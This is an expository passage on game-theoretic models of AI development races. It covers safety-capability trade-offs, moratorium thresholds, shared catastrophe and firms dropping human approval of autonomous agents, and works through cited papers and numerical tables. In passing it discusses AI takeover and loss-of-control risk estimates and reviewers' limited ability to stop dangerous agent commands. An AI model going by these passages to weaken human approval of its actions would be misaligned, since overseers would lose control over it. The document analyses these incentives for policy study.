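In the calculations so far, a restrained firm loses nothing from the mistakes of a rival's agents. This no longer holds if one actor's failure can ruin all. The shared risk gives an actor another reason to stay restrained, because its own agents could ruin it along with its rivals. But once a rival has switched, restraint removes only part of the danger, so the actor has less reason to stay restrained.

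### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* - *s*, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 - *s*. Precautions therefore lower a team's score, but they reduce the risk to everyone if that team wins.

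A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 - *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards its rivals. At *e* = 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity. If the lead is larger than enmity, the winner is completely safe. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below 0.2, which would make winning worth about 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2, because it brings a 40% chance of a success that the second team values at 0.5. If the leader took any more care, the second team would gain by overtaking it.

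Even a cautious leader can therefore be only as safe as its lead allows. Sharing the prize would let it be safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every team to donate part of its winnings. If the winner gave half the prize to causes that all the teams valued as highly as their own success, enmity would in effect fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and the leader's safety would rise from 0.4 to 0.8.

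Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about the teams' capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk if neither team knows either capability. The risk is 33% if each knows only its own and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows it has a close rival cuts its precautions. At lower levels of enmity, though, knowing both capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own.

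### When the better performer can lose

In that model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the trade-off between capability and safety but lets luck affect the result. It uses the difference form of the contest success function, so its decisiveness parameter corresponds to *k*, not *m*. When this parameter is 6, for example, a state that cuts its safety by 0.1 multiplies its odds of winning by about 1.8.

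With finite decisiveness, information is less dangerous, and more of it can make a race safer. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, races in which both states' capabilities are public are riskier than races in which each state knows only its own if decisiveness is above 6, and safer if it is below 6. Races in which neither state knows even its own capability are still at least as safe as either.

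The ranking changes because different states take the greatest risks in the two cases. When capabilities are public, it is evenly matched states, and they restore their precautions quickly as luck becomes more important because cutting safety no longer wins them much. When capabilities are private, it is weak states, since each suspects that it is behind, and they respond more slowly to the growing role of luck. Public information also lets a state that is far behind see that cutting safety would be futile.

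Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of factories turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The researchers suggest that proof of a real Soviet lead might have discouraged the build-up. But they chose such cases to explain the model, so the cases don't test it.

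More decisive races are usually more dangerous in their model, just as a higher *m* usually lowers the threshold when each actor bears the consequences of its own errors.

### A disaster worse than defeat

Neither of these models allows a disaster to be worse than the worst defeat. At an enmity of 1, a state that expects to lose would be no worse off in a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit. Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant tasks, say that each state would gain by breaking it. Roussel and colleagues asked how bad a disaster would have to be for a state to prefer the moratorium out of self-interest.

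In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A pausing state can still win, but more slowly and without risk, so the choice resembles the one between dropping and keeping human approval. A state that wins safely gets 1, and the loser gets 1 - *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* = 1, the loser gets nothing. In a disaster, both states get -*C*, so *C* is the cost of disaster relative to the prize. If a racing state wins, it causes a disaster with probability *r*, which the researchers set at 15%. (They write this as a safety level *s* of 0.85, so *r* = 1 - *s*.)

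When both states race or both pause, each state's chance of winning is a logistic function of its lead in capability, as in the difference form, with 1/σ in place of *k*.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the formula, however, somebody always wins, so σ only determines how much luck matters. A high σ is the same as low decisiveness. If one state races while the other pauses, its odds of winning rise by a factor of e^*B*, where *B* = *r*/σ.

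Let *q* be a state's chance of losing when both states follow the same policy. The "cooperation threshold" is the cost of disaster above which a state pauses if its rival pauses:

C = (Wq/r)(1 - e^(-B)) - 1

The "unilateral-break threshold" is the cost above which a state pauses even if its rival races:

C = ((1 - r)Wq/r)(e^B - 1) - 1

For evenly matched states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.2, these formulas give thresholds of 0.76 and 2.16. Both states race if the loss from a disaster would be less than 0.76 times the prize, and both pause if it would be more than 2.16 times the prize. Between the thresholds, each state does best to copy the other. When luck matters less (σ = 0.1), the thresholds rise to 1.59 and 8.86. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 then lowers them to 0.81 and 5.91.

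Each state has its own pair of thresholds, and together they produce four possible situations:

- **Safe Harmony:** a mutual pause is the only stable outcome, because both states fear disaster more than they want to win.
- **Preemption:** a mutual race is the only stable outcome, even if both states would be better off pausing. This is most common when they are evenly matched.
- **Trust:** a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. The states prefer the pause, but each is afraid of pausing alone.
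- **Subversion:** the state that is ahead pauses, and the one behind races in the hope of overtaking it.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, the third situation. They also argue that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race imply that racing is extremely dangerous. Roussel and colleagues are more cautious, saying that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium. They expect more room as governments and the public come to fear loss of control, and they cite opinion polls and safety summits as signs of that fear. But polls that find public worry about AI don't measure how a government would weigh disaster against a rival's victory.

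### The premium that triggers a switch

Roussel and colleagues took the speed gain as given and solved for the cost of disaster. Solving the same conditions for the odds multiplier *t* shows how large an edge makes a restrained actor switch. It helps to define:

z = r(1 + C) / (Wq)

The top of the fraction is the expected loss from disaster if the actor switches and wins: it forfeits the prize, worth 1, and suffers the cost *C*. The bottom is the most that the actor could gain by switching, because certain victory would remove a chance *q* of losing *W*. The odds multiplier at the threshold is:

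- 1/(1 - z) if the rival is restrained
- 1 + z/(1 - r) if the rival has switched

If *z* is 1 or more, no premium can justify switching first, because even certain victory would not be worth the danger.

The table applies these formulas to equal actors (*q* = 0.5), with *W* = 1 and a 15% risk. The last two columns convert the multipliers into threshold premiums at *m* = 3 in the ratio form. At *m* = 1, the premium is the multiplier minus 1.

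| Cost of disaster | Multiplier, rival restrained | Multiplier, rival switched | Premium, rival restrained | Premium, rival switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C* = 0 | 1.43 | 1.35 | 13% | 11% |
| *C* = 1 | 2.5 | 1.71 | 36% | 19% |
| *C* = 2.4 | None suffices | 2.2 | None suffices | 30% |

At *C* = 0, a disaster destroys the prize but does no other harm. The loser would have received nothing anyway, so the two thresholds are close together. They move apart as disaster becomes more harmful.

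Between the two thresholds, an actor stays restrained only if it believes that its rival will too. Suppose *C* = 1 and autonomy doubles an actor's odds of winning. With a prize of 100, the actor's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival restrained | Rival switched |
|---|---|---|
| Actor stays restrained | 50 | 23.3 |
| Actor switches | 46.7 | 27.5 |

Whether the actor switches first or second, its chance of winning rises by about 17 percentage points. Switching first raises the risk of disaster from zero to 10%, while switching second raises it only from 10% to 15%. The second switch adds less risk because the actor often wins in place of a rival that was just as likely to cause a disaster.

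When each actor's errors harmed only that actor, a rival's switch left the threshold unchanged between equals and raised it for an underdog. In this model, a rival's switch lowers the threshold for everyone, as long as disaster does harm beyond the loss of the prize or the actor isn't certain to lose. A promise of restraint can therefore change what the other side does, if the other side believes it. How sure an actor has to be of that promise depends on what it knows about its rival.

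#### Separating speed from risk

The calculation drops the original model's assumption that the speed gain is tied to the risk. Roussel and colleagues link the two through *B* = *r*/σ, so a safer way of racing is also slower. That suits precautions that take time, but it suits AI agents less well because a better model may be both faster and safer when it works alone.

The difference matters when autonomy becomes safer. With σ = 0.2 and a 15% risk, racing multiplies a state's odds by 2.1, and a mutual pause requires a loss from disaster of at least 0.76. If the risk falls to 7.5%, the multiplier in the original model falls to 1.5 and the required loss rises to 1.08. If the multiplier instead stays at 2.1, the required loss rises to 2.52. Safety research that makes autonomy less dangerous without slowing it down can therefore weaken restraint much more than the original model predicts. It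 also makes each switch less dangerous, so the total risk need not rise.

#### A market that could close

The two firms competing for $600,000 a month face a smaller version of the same problem. If a data leak closed their market for ten years, each would lose $300,000 a month, or $36 million over the ten years, which is 60 times the monthly prize. This example leaves out each firm's private error bill and assumes that the chance of a leak is 0.5% a month if autonomous agents serve the whole market, and proportionately less if they serve only part of it.

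With *C* = 60, *z* is 0.61. At *m* = 1, a firm needs a premium of about 156% to switch while its rival is restrained, but only 61% once the rival has switched. At *m* = 3, the premiums are 37% and 17%. If the chance of a leak is only 0.1% a month, the premiums at *m* = 1 are 14% and 12%, so the rival's choice hardly matters.

### When one actor is ahead

Suppose one actor would win 80% of the time if both stayed restrained. With *C* = 1, *W* = 1 and a 15% risk, no premium justifies that actor switching first. Switching could raise its chance of winning by at most 20 percentage points, but its AI would bring a 15% risk of a disaster in which it loses the prize and an equal amount on top. If its rival has already switched, the actor switches too only if the odds multiplier is above 2.76.

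The weaker actor switches against a restrained leader once the multiplier exceeds 1.6. At *m* = 1, any premium between 60% and 176% therefore leads to Subversion, in which the weaker actor switches and the leader stays restrained.

If autonomy doubles the weaker actor's odds, for example, its chance of winning rises from 20% to 33%, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 5%. The leader's expected payoff falls from 80 to about 62. The leader would lose even more if it switched too, because its own AI would then be the most likely cause of a disaster. The weaker actor gains by switching whatever the leader does, so neither trust nor a promise by the leader would restrain it. It would stay restrained only if it received a share of the prize or faced a penalty for switching.

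### How bad a disaster has to be

With a 15% risk and equal actors, no premium can justify switching first if *C* is above 2.33. This limit rises to 9 at a 5% risk and 49 at a 1% risk. A small risk can therefore support mutual restraint if the disaster is bad enough.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, makes the same point with a simpler model in which an actor that builds superintelligence alone is certain to win. The model measures gains and losses relative to a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. Mutual restraint becomes stable at a 10% risk of disaster if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at a 1% risk if disaster is 99 times as bad.

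One reader replied that winning might be worth more to the people in charge than these ratios suggest. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see winning as the difference between dying and living almost forever. The ratio can also be low because an actor counts only its own losses, which limited liability may cap.

Fear of disaster restrains an actor less once a rival has switched. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a large enough premium then always justifies following. Even if the loss from disaster is 99 times the prize and the risk is 15%, an equal actor follows when the odds multiplier exceeds about 36, which requires a premium of only 43% at *m* = 10. With a multiplier that large, the rival almost always wins if the actor stays restrained, so restraint prevents few disasters.

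### Who can cause the disaster

That result depends on the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. This assumption is reasonable if the first superintelligence would prevent any other, but a losing firm's agents can still leak data, and a losing laboratory can still lose control of its AI. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a loser might keep developing AI and add to the risk.

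*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) instead assumes that two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated programme, and that both suffer the same loss if either accelerates. Once one has accelerated, the other adds nothing to the loss by following, so it always follows. Mutual restraint is stable only if the loss exceeds what a country would gain by accelerating alone.

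The table shows the calculated odds multiplier at the threshold under each of four assumptions, for equal actors with *W* = 1, *C* = 1 and *r* = 15%.

| Source of disaster | Rival restrained | Rival switched |
|---|---|---|
| Only the winner's AI, with a 15% risk if the winner has switched | 2.5 | 1.71 |
| Any switched actor's AI, with a separate 15% risk for each | 3.25 | 2.64 |
| Any switched actor's AI, with each adding 7.5 points of risk | 1.64 | 1.64 |
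| A single 15% risk, whether one actor switches or both | 3.25 | Anything above 1 |

How a rival's switch affects an actor's threshold depends on how much danger the second switch adds. The rival's choice has no effect if the second switch adds as much danger as the first, but if it adds none, an actor has no reason for restraint once its rival has switched. With separate risks, the second switch adds nearly as much danger as the first, and a high enough cost *C* can keep an actor restrained even after its rival has switched. If *C* is above about 2.8, no premium justifies following the rival.

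These differences help explain two claims that seem to conflict. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* says, in a comment by its author, that if a loser's AI can also cause disaster, pausing can become the only equilibrium at high levels of risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues divide a given risk between the two states, as in the third row, so each state's precautions protect it less. The comment adds a second source of risk, as in the second row, so each actor has more to fear from its own AI.

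Gan also models a case in which a failure at any laboratory ruins them all, and calculates how much one laboratory's restraint reduces the risk. In the main example, three laboratories each devote half of their computing power to making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one laboratory cuts its share to 0.06%, the others reduce theirs to 35% and the chance falls to 57%. If all three cut their shares to 0.06%, it falls to 6%. Restraint by one laboratory thus lowers the chance of catastrophe about a quarter as much as a common rule would. These figures are illustrative and are not estimates for real laboratories.

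#### The argument that fear of disaster deters nobody

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence. If the leader's system fails, both suffer the same loss. Because this loss reduces the payoffs from leading and following equally, its size doesn't affect the point at which a country would rather lead than follow. Tan calls the range in which countries deploy despite expecting a net loss the "suicide region".

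The algebra is right for that comparison, but the comparison assumes that somebody will deploy now and at the same level of risk, which leaves out the possibility that both countries wait. Tan defends this by saying that the model describes a race already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before it starts. The result is therefore close to the last row of the table, where a restrained actor faces a rival that has switched. It doesn't show that two restrained actors would both switch.

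Tan also describes a "saviour premium", an extra incentive for a country that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, an actor might believe that its autonomous AI would cause a disaster in 5% of its wins, and its rival's AI in 25% of the rival's wins. If the rival has switched and doubled its odds, the total risk of disaster is 16.7% if the actor stays restrained and 15% if it switches too. The actor would then switch no matter how much it feared disaster. If each side believed its own AI was safer, both could switch for this reason, and at least one would be wrong.

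### Doubts about the inputs

Roussel and colleagues' 15% risk is a judgement informed by surveys of AI researchers, not a figure calculated from them. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In another, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%.

Other published figures vary widely. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's 75% for rapid development at full speed, and also reports 25% from the forecasting group Samotsvety for an AI takeover by 2100, and survey medians of 5% to 10%. With *C* = 1 and equal actors, risks across this range give very different thresholds:

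| Risk if a switched actor wins | Multiplier, rival restrained | Multiplier, rival switched |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| 15% | 2.5 | 1.71 |
| 25% | None suffices | 2.33 |
| 75% | None suffices | 13 |

None of these estimates quite measures the danger that an actor adds by switching, which is the quantity used in the model. The surveys cover AI as a whole, including AI that careful developers build. The model also assumes that a restrained winner never causes a disaster, although human reviewers miss things.

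Fear of disaster is a strong reason to keep human approval only if the approval prevents disasters. If approval reduced the risk from 15% to 5% instead of to zero, the multipliers at *C* = 1 would fall from 2.5 to 1.73 and from 1.71 to 1.47. Testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers prevented the same proportion of disasters, both multipliers would be about 1.1.

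Another objection is that the model's actors choose only once, while real ones can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms adjust their speed at any time and finds a similar pattern. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate levels both are possible, and at high levels only restraint is. These three regions correspond to Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony, so they don't depend on the actors choosing only once. However, their boundaries depend on timing, including how quickly a firm notices that its rival has sped up.

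## How rivals' risk tolerance moves the threshold

A rival may let its agents act alone at a premium that wouldn't persuade a restrained actor to drop human approval. People would probably call such a rival risk tolerant, but it could have any of three reasons:

- It doesn't mind gambles, so a 10% chance of losing $300,000 troubles it no more than a certain loss of $30,000.
- It gives little weight to a disaster that would ruin everyone.
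- Somebody else would pay for most of the damage.

Economists usually use "risk tolerance" to mean only a taste for gambles. A firm may also take risks because others bear the losses. Stricter liability law would restrain that firm, but not one that already pays in full for the harm it causes and doesn't mind the gamble.

### An actor's own attitude to risk

Economists describe risk aversion with a utility function, a formula for how much a given amount of wealth is worth to its owner. A common choice is the square root, which makes going from 0 to 50 worth as much as going from 50 to 200. Suppose *m* is 1 and an actor with this utility function and wealth of 50 competes with an equal rival for an indivisible prize of 100. (In the running example, these amounts would be reserves of $300,000 and a single contract worth $600,000.) While both are restrained, the actor is equally likely to end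 up with 150 or 50, so its average utility is 9.66.

If errors always reduce the payoff by 5, switching leaves the actor with 145 if it wins and 45 if it loses. It then needs a 55.3% chance of winning to be as well off as before, which takes a premium of 24%. A risk-neutral actor needs 22%. Risk aversion makes little difference here because the contest is a gamble whether or not the actor switches.

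Now suppose the actor has a 10% chance of losing 50 to errors. The average loss is still 5, but the actor needs a 58.2% chance of winning, and its threshold rises to 39%. Most of the increase is due to one outcome, with a probability of only about 4%, in which the actor loses both the contest and the 50 and has nothing left.

| Actor | Threshold with a certain cost of 5 | Threshold with a 10% chance of losing 50 |
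|---|---|---|
| Wealth of 500, indivisible prize | 22.2% | 22.7% |
| Wealth of 50, indivisible prize | 23.9% | 39.4% |
| Wealth of 50, prize divided by output | 22.2% | 25.8% |

A rich actor can nearly ignore the difference between a steady cost and a rare loss. A poorer actor can do so only if the contestants divide the prize, because it then always has some income to absorb the loss. An indivisible prize therefore gives a risk-averse actor a reason for restraint, but makes no difference to a risk-neutral one.

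At a premium of 39%, the poorer actor would gain by switching if it could insure against the loss for less than about 7.8.

Limited liability can make a cautious actor look tolerant of risk. If somebody else bears four fifths of the loss, the cautious actor faces a 10% chance of losing only 10, and its threshold falls from 39% to 5%. A risk-neutral actor that bears the whole loss has a threshold of 22%, so at a premium of 10%, only the cautious actor would switch.

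### Whether caution makes a contestant weaker

Attitudes to risk also affect how much contestants spend. At *m* = 1, spending is like buying lottery tickets. *Risk aversion and prudence in contests* (Sahm, 2017) describes two opposing effects. Risk-averse contestants have a reason to buy fewer tickets, because the money they keep is certain, and a reason to buy more, because each ticket makes losing less likely. Economists call the second motive self-protection.

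Sahm gives an example in which the two effects cancel out. One contestant is risk-neutral, caring only about the expected payoff, and the other also dislikes variance, a measure of how spread out the outcomes are. Both spend a quarter of the prize and win half the time. Variance is highest when the chance of winning is 50%, so a slightly higher or lower chance barely changes it, and the cautious contestant has no reason to spend more or less than the risk-neutral one.

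Prudence is usually the deciding factor. In this theory, a prudent contestant would rather face a given gamble when it is richer than when it is poorer. Spending leaves a contestant poorer whether it wins or loses, so prudence is a reason to spend less. *Risk and Risk Aversion Effects in Contests with Contingent Payments* (Liu, Rettenmaier and colleagues, 2017) summarises earlier results by the economist Nicolas Treich, which show that identical contestants who are risk-averse and prudent spend less than identical risk-neutral ones, and less still when the value of the prize is uncertain.

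The effect of risk aversion also depends on whether the contestants have limited liability. *Risk Aversion in Contests* (Skaperdas and Gan, 1995) finds that under limited liability, the more risk-averse of two contestants always has the better chance of winning. Without limited liability there is no single answer, and if the contestants share the prize according to effort, risk aversion has no effect.

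In contests where only the winner pays, Liu and colleagues found a reversal similar to the one under limited liability. One of their examples is a young golfer whose sponsor covers all expenses in return for a share of any winnings. The golfer pays nothing for effort after a defeat. More effort reduces what the golfer keeps after a win but makes a defeat less likely, much as insurance does, so risk-averse contestants make more effort.

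The same reversal can apply to switching, so that a more cautious owner switches at a smaller premium. Suppose a start-up will close if it loses the contest, so it pays for its agents' errors, at a cost of 10, only if it wins. With the same wealth and prize as before, a risk-neutral owner needs a premium of 25% to switch, but a risk-averse owner with square-root utility needs only 19%.

#### Boldness against ability

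March and Sahm's *Contests as Selection Mechanisms* studies contests between an abler player and a bolder one. When the prize is small, neither player has much at stake, so the abler player is the favourite. If the gap in boldness is large enough relative to the gap in ability, a large enough prize makes the bolder player the favourite instead. Both players spend more as the prize grows, but the bolder player's spending eventually grows faster.

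In their illustration, the abler player's spending is twice as effective, but that player is also four times as risk-averse. A calculation with their formula shows that the bolder player becomes the favourite only if the abler one is extremely cautious. The prize must be so large that the abler player would trade a 50% chance of winning it for a guaranteed 16% of its value. The bolder player would want at least 37%, and a risk-neutral player 50%.

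A laboratory contest with 30 rounds tested the theory. Players received 600 points each round and competed for a prize of 200 points in the first 20 rounds and 1,000 in the last ten. In some sessions, one player's spending counted double. As the theory predicts, greater risk aversion lowered a player's chance of winning, except when that player was already well ahead. But players who were bolder and less able never became favourites, even when competing for the larger prize.

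A risk-tolerant but weaker developer is unlikely to overtake an abler one just by spending more freely. Risk tolerance may matter more when there are many contestants. *Risk aversion in symmetric and asymmetric contests* (Cornes and Hartley, 2008) shows that competition among many contestants can drive out all but the least risk-averse. In such a market, a restrained firm's remaining rivals are likely to be more risk-tolerant than the average firm that entered.

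### When a tolerant rival changes the threshold

A risk-tolerant rival switches at a lower productivity premium and takes some business from a restrained actor. The restrained actor's own threshold changes only if the rival's switch changes what the actor would gain or lose by following.

If two firms are equal, risk-neutral and bear only their own losses, one firm's switch doesn't change the other's threshold. A firm that had no reason to switch before its rival did should therefore accept the lost business. If the firms are unequal, the favourite's threshold falls when a risk-tolerant underdog switches, and the underdog's threshold rises when a risk-tolerant favourite switches.

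Even between equals, a bold rival that switches first can make a cautious actor more reluctant to switch. The cautious actor with wealth of 50 and a 10% chance of losing 50 has a threshold of 39% against a restrained rival and 44% against one that has switched. Switching first would give it a better than even chance of winning the prize, which could cover a large loss in the same month, whereas following would only restore an even chance.

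A shared disaster usually has the opposite effect. In Roussel and colleagues' model, suppose the restrained actor thinks a disaster would destroy the prize and do further harm equal to the prize's value (*C* = 1), while the rival counts only the lost prize (*C* = 0). Each actor's AI has a 15% risk of causing a disaster if that actor switches and wins. At *m* = 3, the rival switches first at a premium of 13%. The restrained actor would switch first only at 36%, but once the rival has switched, it follows at 19%.

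At a premium of 25%, two actors that both fear disaster can stay restrained. If a tolerant rival replaces one of them, both actors switch, and the cautious actor's expected payoff falls from 50% to 27.5% of the prize. At a premium of 15%, the tolerant rival switches alone. The cautious actor is still worse off because of the rival's choice, but it would be even worse off if it switched too.

#### Acting on a suspicion

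An actor often can't see whether its rival still requires human approval. Let *b* be the probability it gives to the rival having switched. For equal actors with *W* = 1, its odds multiplier at the threshold is:

t = (0.5 + y) / (0.5 + y - r(1 + C)), where y = br(0.5 + C)

The table uses *r* = 15% and *C* = 1.

| Belief that the rival has switched | Odds multiplier needed | Threshold at *m* = 3 |
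|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 | 36% |
| 25% | 2.17 | 29% |
| 50% | 1.96 | 25% |
| 75% | 1.81 | 22% |
| 100% | 1.71 | 19% |

The actor's first doubts about its rival's restraint have the most effect. The multiplier falls by 0.33 as the actor's estimate of the chance that its rival has switched rises from 0 to 25%, but by only 0.11 as the estimate rises from 75% to 100%. Doubt has an even stronger effect when the actor fears disaster more. At *C* = 2.4, no premium is large enough if the actor is sure of its rival's restraint, but a premium of 51% is enough at *m* = 3 if the actor sees a 50% chance that the rival has switched.

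The same formula shows how much an actor must trust its rival to stay restrained. If autonomy doubles an actor's odds of winning and *C* is 1, the actor should switch once it thinks there is more than a 44% chance that its rival has switched. Suppose two laboratories are in this position, but each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other has *C* = 0 and will switch regardless. Both then switch, although neither is risk-tolerant and both would have preferred mutual restraint.

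Public statements by laboratory heads fit this pattern. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote a discussion at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. But such statements are weak evidence, because the head of a laboratory that intended to race could say the same.

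Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that develop a dangerous technology until they choose to stop for good. Each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. In the part of the model that deals with trust, a firm always prefers to stop if its rival will stop too. Their results depend on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational:

- With low trust, both firms keep going until disaster strikes.
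- With intermediate trust, stopping at once and never stopping are both equilibria.
- With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

The calculation for the two laboratories has no equivalent of the high-trust result in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm can stop and wait for its rival to notice. The laboratories choose only once and can't react to each other, so if autonomy doubles an actor's odds, mutual switching remains an equilibrium however much they trust each other.

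Greater transparency doesn't always help in this model. When firms discover sooner that a rival has stopped, each has more reason to wait for the other to stop first. At intermediate trust, a moderate improvement in transparency can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop at once, though that equilibrium returns if detection becomes fast enough.

### Prizes that reward gambling

A rival with no taste for risk may still take risks because of how the prize is awarded. Suppose three equal firms each settle 100 requests a day with supervised agents, and the best performer takes the whole prize. If one firm let its agents work unsupervised, they would settle either 130 or 70, with equal chances. Its average output would still be 100, so the average autonomy premium is zero. But switching would raise its chance of winning from one third to one half. That gain is worth about 17% of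 the prize, far more than an error cost of 5%.

If the firms instead divided the prize in proportion to output, the same gamble would reduce the firm's average share from 33.3% to 32.7%, because an extra 30 requests would raise its share by less than a shortfall of 30 would lower it.

With only two equal firms, the gamble would leave each firm's chance of winning at one half, but it would help a firm that was behind. A firm that settles 100 requests against a rival's 120 always loses when the best performer wins, and it would need a 20% premium to draw level. With agents that settle either 130 or 70 requests with equal probability, it would win half the time without any increase in average output. The leader has the opposite incentive, since it is already certain to win and unpredictable agents could only reduce its chances.

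Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2016), in *Grind or Gamble?*, tested whether prizes have this effect by having 237 people in Copenhagen compete in groups of three. Participants imagined firing an old cannon, and the prizes depended on whose shot went furthest. They could pay to move the cannon forward, which made every shot longer, or to lengthen its barrel, which made both very long and very short shots more likely. The researchers called these choices effort and spread. Each could range from 0 to 30, and the total prize money was always 360 Danish crowns.

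| Prizes for first, second and third place | Average effort | Average spread | Predicted spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | 17.5 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 180, 180, 0 | 17.1 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 150, 120, 90 | 13.8 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 210, 120, 30 | 17.3 | 4.8 | 0 |

Participants bought the most spread when the winner took everything. They bought significantly less under the first two alternatives in the table (*p* < 0.001). The evidence that they bought less under the 210-120-30 scheme is weaker (*p* = 0.024), and that difference was not significant when the researchers compared only the first scheme each group played.

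The prizes explain only part of the risk-taking. Participants bought a spread of about four even when the optimal amount in theory was zero, and the winner-take-all prize added at most 1.7 to that. That prize also did not significantly increase effort compared with the scheme that rewarded everyone except the loser. The participants who bought the most effort tended to buy the most spread, so a customer that refuses to deal with suppliers that take big risks may lose some of the hardest-working ones.

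*Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) is more favourable to winner-take-all prizes. In its model, contestants choose their effort and can add any randomness to their output that leaves the average unchanged. Awarding the whole prize to the winner produces the highest average effort under a wide variety of cost assumptions. But unequal prizes also encourage contestants to take big risks, so the organiser may have to choose between higher output and more predictable output.

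Whoever awards the prize can therefore influence how risk-tolerant AI contestants appear. A government that gives one laboratory an entire contract encourages the others to try agents with unpredictable results, even if their managers dislike risk. The experiment suggests that punishing only the worst performer could reduce this incentive without much loss of effort. But it did not include errors that hurt other contestants, and its participants risked only small sums.

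### Telling a tolerant rival from a careful one

A rival may also switch early because it has better safeguards. If automatic checks stop most of its agents' serious errors, it can drop human approval for a small productivity edge and still be as cautious as anyone else. To outsiders, it looks the same as a rival that doesn't care about the risk.

Rivals' risk tolerance hardly matters to a restrained actor when each firm bears only its own losses, but it can matter a great deal when a disaster is shared. The table gives the odds multiplier at which an actor follows a rival that has switched, assuming the actor's own AI carries a 15% risk.

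| Risk from the rival's AI if the rival wins | Multiplier at *C* = 1 | Multiplier at *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.80 | None suffices |
| 15% | 1.71 | 4.88 |
| 25% | 1.63 | 2.78 |

Suppose a disaster would make the actor lose ten times the value of the prize. It should never follow a rival whose AI carries a 5% risk, because it would replace a fairly safe winner with a more dangerous one. If it thinks the rival's AI carries a 25% risk, it should follow when autonomy multiplies its odds by at least 2.78, which requires a productivity premium of 41% when *m* = 3.

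Actors have a motive to see their rivals as dangerous. Tan notes that the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI have all justified their pace by claiming to be safer than their competitors. In Tan's model, an actor that believes it is safer than its rivals deploys sooner the more it fears disaster. In the last section's example, where the actor put its own risk at 5% and that of a rival that had switched at 25%, this holds only if the odds multiplier is above 1.5. Below that, greater fear is a reason for restraint, because switching would less often let the actor win instead of the rival.

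Rivals' past behaviour is a poor guide to their attitudes to risk. In an example from Cornes and Hartley, three of ten identical, risk-averse contestants compete and seven stay out, so different choices needn't reflect different attitudes. Ireland (2004) shows that more risk-averse players may even compete more aggressively.

Schmidt, Shupp and Walker compared people's choices in three contests that are equivalent for risk-neutral players. No mixture of risk attitudes could explain the results if everyone played a best response. A model that also allowed for mistakes came much closer. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' measured risk attitudes did not predict who would choose unsafe development.

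Audits could provide better evidence. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race because each laboratory gains as much from speed as before. The table suggests that audits could still help, since a laboratory would have less reason to follow its rival if an audit lowered its estimate of the rival's risk from 25% to 5%. Bad results would give it more reason to follow.

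A rival can also try to show how it would use a victory. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that may gain a decisive advantage from AI. Only that state knows whether it would use the advantage to violate another state's sovereignty, and the other state may start a preventive war out of fear. A state that would respect the other's sovereignty therefore wants to prove it, but a promise alone is not enough because an aggressive state could make the same one.

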